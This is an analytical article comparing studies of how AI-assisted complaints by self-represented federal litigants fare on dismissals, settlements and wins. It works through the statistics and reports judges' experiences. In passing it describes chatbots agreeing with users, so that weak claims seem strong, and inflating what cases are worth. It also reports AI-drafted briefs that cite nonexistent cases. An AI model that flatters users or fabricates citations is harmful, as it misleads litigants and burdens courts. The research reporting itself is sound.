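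Georgetown Law interprets the same numbers more hopefully. It argues that if people without lawyers are losing less and settling more, calling their cases a burden becomes harder to justify. But a dismissal also usually leaves a plaintiff with nothing. The share of cases ending in either a dismissal or a loss fell from 79 to 76 percent, a much smaller improvement than the drop in losses alone suggests.

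Some of the drop in losses may come from a change in which side lacks a lawyer. Shah and Levy's outcome figures include self-represented defendants as well as plaintiffs. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer made up about 19 percent of pro se cases in 2015–2022 but only 9 percent in 2025. If self-represented defendants lost half of the cases that end quickly and self-represented plaintiffs lost 12 percent, this change alone would lower the overall loss rate in those cases from 19 to about 15 percent.

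The counts changed far more than the percentages. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, while dismissals rose from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, roughly two and a half additional dismissals for every additional settlement. The data don't show the settlement amounts or how many of these suits AI made possible.

### What an average over all cases can hide

AI-assisted complaints could be faring noticeably worse without changing these averages much. *The New Pro Se* found a dismissal rate of 61.1 percent for complaints flagged for AI-like wording and 53.6 percent for others. Flagged complaints made up about 17.5 percent of that comparison, so the overall rate was

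(0.175 × 61.1) + (0.825 × 53.6) ≈ 54.9 percent

The flagged complaints raised the average by only 1.3 points, less than half the change that Shah and Levy regard as small.

AI can also improve some plaintiffs' results and bring in many weaker cases while leaving the overall settlement rate almost unchanged. In a hypothetical group of 180 plaintiffs, 100 would have sued without AI and 80 would not. AI helps the first group, and their settlements rise from 20 to 28. The other 80 have weaker claims, and only 13 of them settle. The settlement rate for all 180 is then 23 percent, close to the original 20 percent.

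The 180-day window also leaves out slower cases. Before AI, only about a third of pro se cases ended in that time with an outcome that Shah and Levy could classify. If a chatbot helped a complaint survive the first motion to dismiss but the plaintiff lost a year later, their figures wouldn't include that loss.

### The complaints in *The New Pro Se*

Cohen-Sasson studied 12,842 complaints that self-represented plaintiffs filed in fiscal years 2018 to 2025, and matched 97 percent of them to court records showing how each case ended. The complaints come from two categories, civil rights and "other statutory", which make up about 37 percent of the 2.8 million federal cases in his filing counts.

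His measure ranks each complaint from 0 to 1 on three features of its wording and flags it if the ranks add up to more than 2.25. Ranks of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 total 2.3, which is enough for a flag. Ranks of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 total only 2.2, so a complaint can rank very high on two features and still not be flagged.

The three features appeared together more often after ChatGPT's release, as one would expect if they had a common source. This makes the measure more credible as a sign of AI. Before ChatGPT, complaints scored in the top quarter on all three features 1.3 times as often as they would if the features were unrelated. Afterward, that ratio was 2.6.

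Flags on individual complaints are still unreliable. About 17.5 percent of the non-form complaints in the outcome comparison are flagged, but the estimated rise since ChatGPT is only 13.9 percentage points. The difference suggests that about one in five flagged complaints would have been flagged even without AI. The unflagged group must also contain some AI-assisted complaints.

The table compares the two groups among non-form complaints filed after ChatGPT's release.

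| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| First-time filers | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Plaintiffs with a fee waiver | 27.3% | 24.4% |
| Plaintiffs with a name classified as female | 19.7% | 15.0% |
| Ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Dismissed | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear winner | 6.4% | 8.4% |

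The difference in fee waivers could easily be due to chance, so the study provides no evidence that AI-assisted drafting is concentrated among the poorest plaintiffs. The gender difference is borderline statistically, and it depends on software that guesses gender from names.

Flagged complaints cite more law, which makes them look more like a lawyer's work. Among complaints written on court forms, however, the flagged ones have fewer citations than the rest.

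### More dismissals, and more of them early

The gap in dismissals is 7.5 percentage points. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 2 to 13 points, so some gap probably exists, but its size is uncertain. Cohen-Sasson counted cases that judges dismissed because the plaintiff stopped pursuing them, the court lacked jurisdiction, or for other reasons, but not settlements or cases that plaintiffs dropped voluntarily. Most of the gap comes from the "other" category, which doesn't specify what was wrong with the complaint.

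If AI-assisted complaints fare worse, errors in flagging them probably make the observed gap smaller than the true one. For example, if 80 percent of the flagged complaints and 20 percent of the others were AI-assisted, an observed gap of 7.5 points would imply a true gap of 7.5 ÷ (0.8 − 0.2), or 12.5 points.

When a case ends before the defendant has to answer, the defendant saves money and the court avoids months of motions. But a judge or staff attorney still has to read the complaint and explain why it fails. Cohen-Sasson argues that courts are especially exposed to this kind of screening work.

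### Reconciling the win rates

Shah and Levy report that self-represented people won under 1 percent of cases, while *The New Pro Se* reports 6.4 and 8.4 percent. The figures differ mainly because the two studies use different denominators.

| | Shah and Levy | *The New Pro Se* |
|---|---|---|
| Wins divided by | Wins, losses, settlements and dismissals | Wins and losses only |
| Self-represented people included | Plaintiffs and defendants | Plaintiffs |
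| Types of case | All non-prisoner civil cases | Civil rights and "other statutory", non-form complaints |
| Time allowed | 180 days | Any case that had ended |

Among cases with a clear winner, Cohen-Sasson's percentages correspond to 3 wins in 47 flagged cases and 28 in 333 others. As a share of all the cases that had ended, 406 flagged and 1,911 others, those wins would be 0.7 and 1.5 percent. If self-represented people won 0.5 percent of the cases in Shah and Levy's data and lost 13 percent, they won 0.5 ÷ 13.5, or about 4 percent, of those with a clear winner. In both studies, then, people without lawyers rarely won a judgment.

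The difference between 6.4 and 8.4 percent means very little, because one more win among the flagged cases would have raised their rate to 8.5 percent, slightly above the other cases' rate. The 95 percent interval for the flagged group runs from about 2 to 17 percent, so this comparison can't rule out that AI substantially improved or worsened plaintiffs' chances.

### Timing, case type or weaker claims

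The dismissal gap may partly reflect differences in how long cases had to finish, a problem Shah and Levy's window was designed to avoid. About a quarter of the matched complaints filed after ChatGPT's release were still pending. AI-flagged complaints became more common over time, so they tend to be newer, and those that have already ended are disproportionately ones that ended quickly. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could affect his results, but he didn't track every case for the same length of time.

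An invented example shows how this could create a gap. Suppose AI makes no difference. Of every 100 complaints, 40 end within six months, 28 of them by dismissal, and 60 end later, 27 of them by dismissal, so the true dismissal rate is 55 percent for both flagged complaints and the others. But 60 percent of flagged complaints were filed too recently for the slower cases among them to have ended, compared with 30 percent of the others.

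| Per 1,000 complaints | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Ended so far | 640 | 820 |
| Dismissed so far | 388 | 469 |
| Apparent dismissal rate | 60.6% | 57.2% |

Timing alone produces a gap of more than three points, almost half the gap Cohen-Sasson found. Applying a fixed window to his matched complaints would show how much of his gap remains.

Case type is less likely to explain the whole gap, because the study covers only two broad categories. If flagged complaints were 30 percentage points more likely to be civil rights suits, judges would have to dismiss civil rights suits 25 points more often than "other statutory" suits to produce a 7.5-point difference. Smaller differences could still explain part of the gap. The civil rights category includes job discrimination and police misconduct, and flagged complaints are more common in some regions, where judges may dismiss cases more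 readily. The published comparison doesn't adjust for any of these differences.

Cohen-Sasson proposes three explanations that involve AI more directly:

- Chatbots may improve the look of a complaint without improving its substance. Federal judges ask whether the facts alleged make the claim plausible, and extra citations don't supply missing facts.
- Cheaper drafting may bring in claims that people would not otherwise have considered worth the effort.
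- Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so they may persuade people that weak claims are strong.

The experience of Allison Goddard, a federal magistrate judge in California, fits the third explanation. She told Kim that people without lawyers often get bad advice from ChatGPT about what their cases are worth. One plaintiff who had slipped and fallen in a store wanted $700,000, far more than the claim justified. Goddard explained why the figure was wrong and suggested a lower one. Such advice could also make people turn down reasonable settlements, which wouldn't show up as a flaw in the complaint.

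Cohen-Sasson says his study can't separate these explanations. The study also doesn't show that AI harmed anyone's case. People with weak claims or little experience may rely most on chatbots, and they might have done even worse alone. Flagged complaints come more often from first-time filers, which fits that possibility. It would be useful to check whether complaints that scored high before ChatGPT were also dismissed more often. If they were, the gap would have more to do with who writes that way than with AI.

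### Clearer filings and more of them

Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, told Kim that she was seeing more filings from people without lawyers, which she partly attributes to AI, and that these filings were better drafted. She gets through AI-drafted motions faster than those litigants write themselves, although she has to watch for invented cases and other errors. She also finds that litigants who have rehearsed with a chatbot answer her questions more confidently.

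Braswell may be more favorable to the technology than most judges. She uses AI to vet court documents, and Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026) reports that she co-founded a consortium to help judges learn about it. But Vera Scanlon, chief magistrate judge of the Eastern District of New York, has had a similar experience. She said she had seen "better pleadings" and better-informed responses to motions to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*. She also recalled a brief that seemed to make sense but cited cases that didn't exist.

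Scanlon's example shows how clear writing can create work. A judge has to check a fluent brief line by line because, unlike a garbled one, it doesn't show at once that it needs care. Judges have complained that fake citations distract from the merits of cases, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

Clearer writing makes up for the added volume only if it saves enough time. With 158 percent more entries from pro se cases, a judge would have to spend about 61 percent less time on each entry to keep the total time unchanged. Braswell's account makes it believable that clearer writing saves some time, but nobody has measured how much.

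Clearer complaints can still lead to more dismissals, because a judge can understand a claim and see that the law doesn't support it. Levy, explaining to Kim why AI hasn't helped people win, said that a lawsuit is a complex task and "not all of it is just drafting text."

### What Stanford's results can say about quality

The Stanford results published so far measure how often people use AI, but not how their cases end. Pfefferkorn's warning that signs of AI don't indicate a filing's quality therefore applies to the Santa Clara figures as well as the federal ones. The researchers wrote that AI in the law is "a question of how, not whether", according to KQED.

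Ho says many self-represented people use AI for legal research. Some of the benefit would never appear in court records, so studies of complaints can't measure it. For example, a tenant who learns from a chatbot that the deadline to sue has passed may decide not to file, saving the filing fee and sparing the court a case.

The Stanford study is also a poor tool for judging the quality of AI-drafted complaints. The Stanford HAI team built its benchmark from filings with fake citations, so it may detect careless AI use better than careful use. If complaints that resemble those filings fared badly, carelessness could be the reason.

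With that caution, the team could extend its method to outcomes without deciding which individual complaints involved AI. It would estimate the AI-assisted share separately for dismissed complaints and for all complaints, then calculate

dismissal rate with AI = AI share of dismissed complaints × overall dismissal rate ÷ AI share of all complaints

If AI assistance appeared in 35 percent of all complaints and 40 percent of dismissed ones, and judges dismissed half of all complaints, they would have dismissed 57 percent of AI-assisted complaints (40 × 50 ÷ 35) and 46 percent of the rest. The team would need to follow every case for the same length of time and compare similar types of case, or the result would have the same weaknesses as the federal result.
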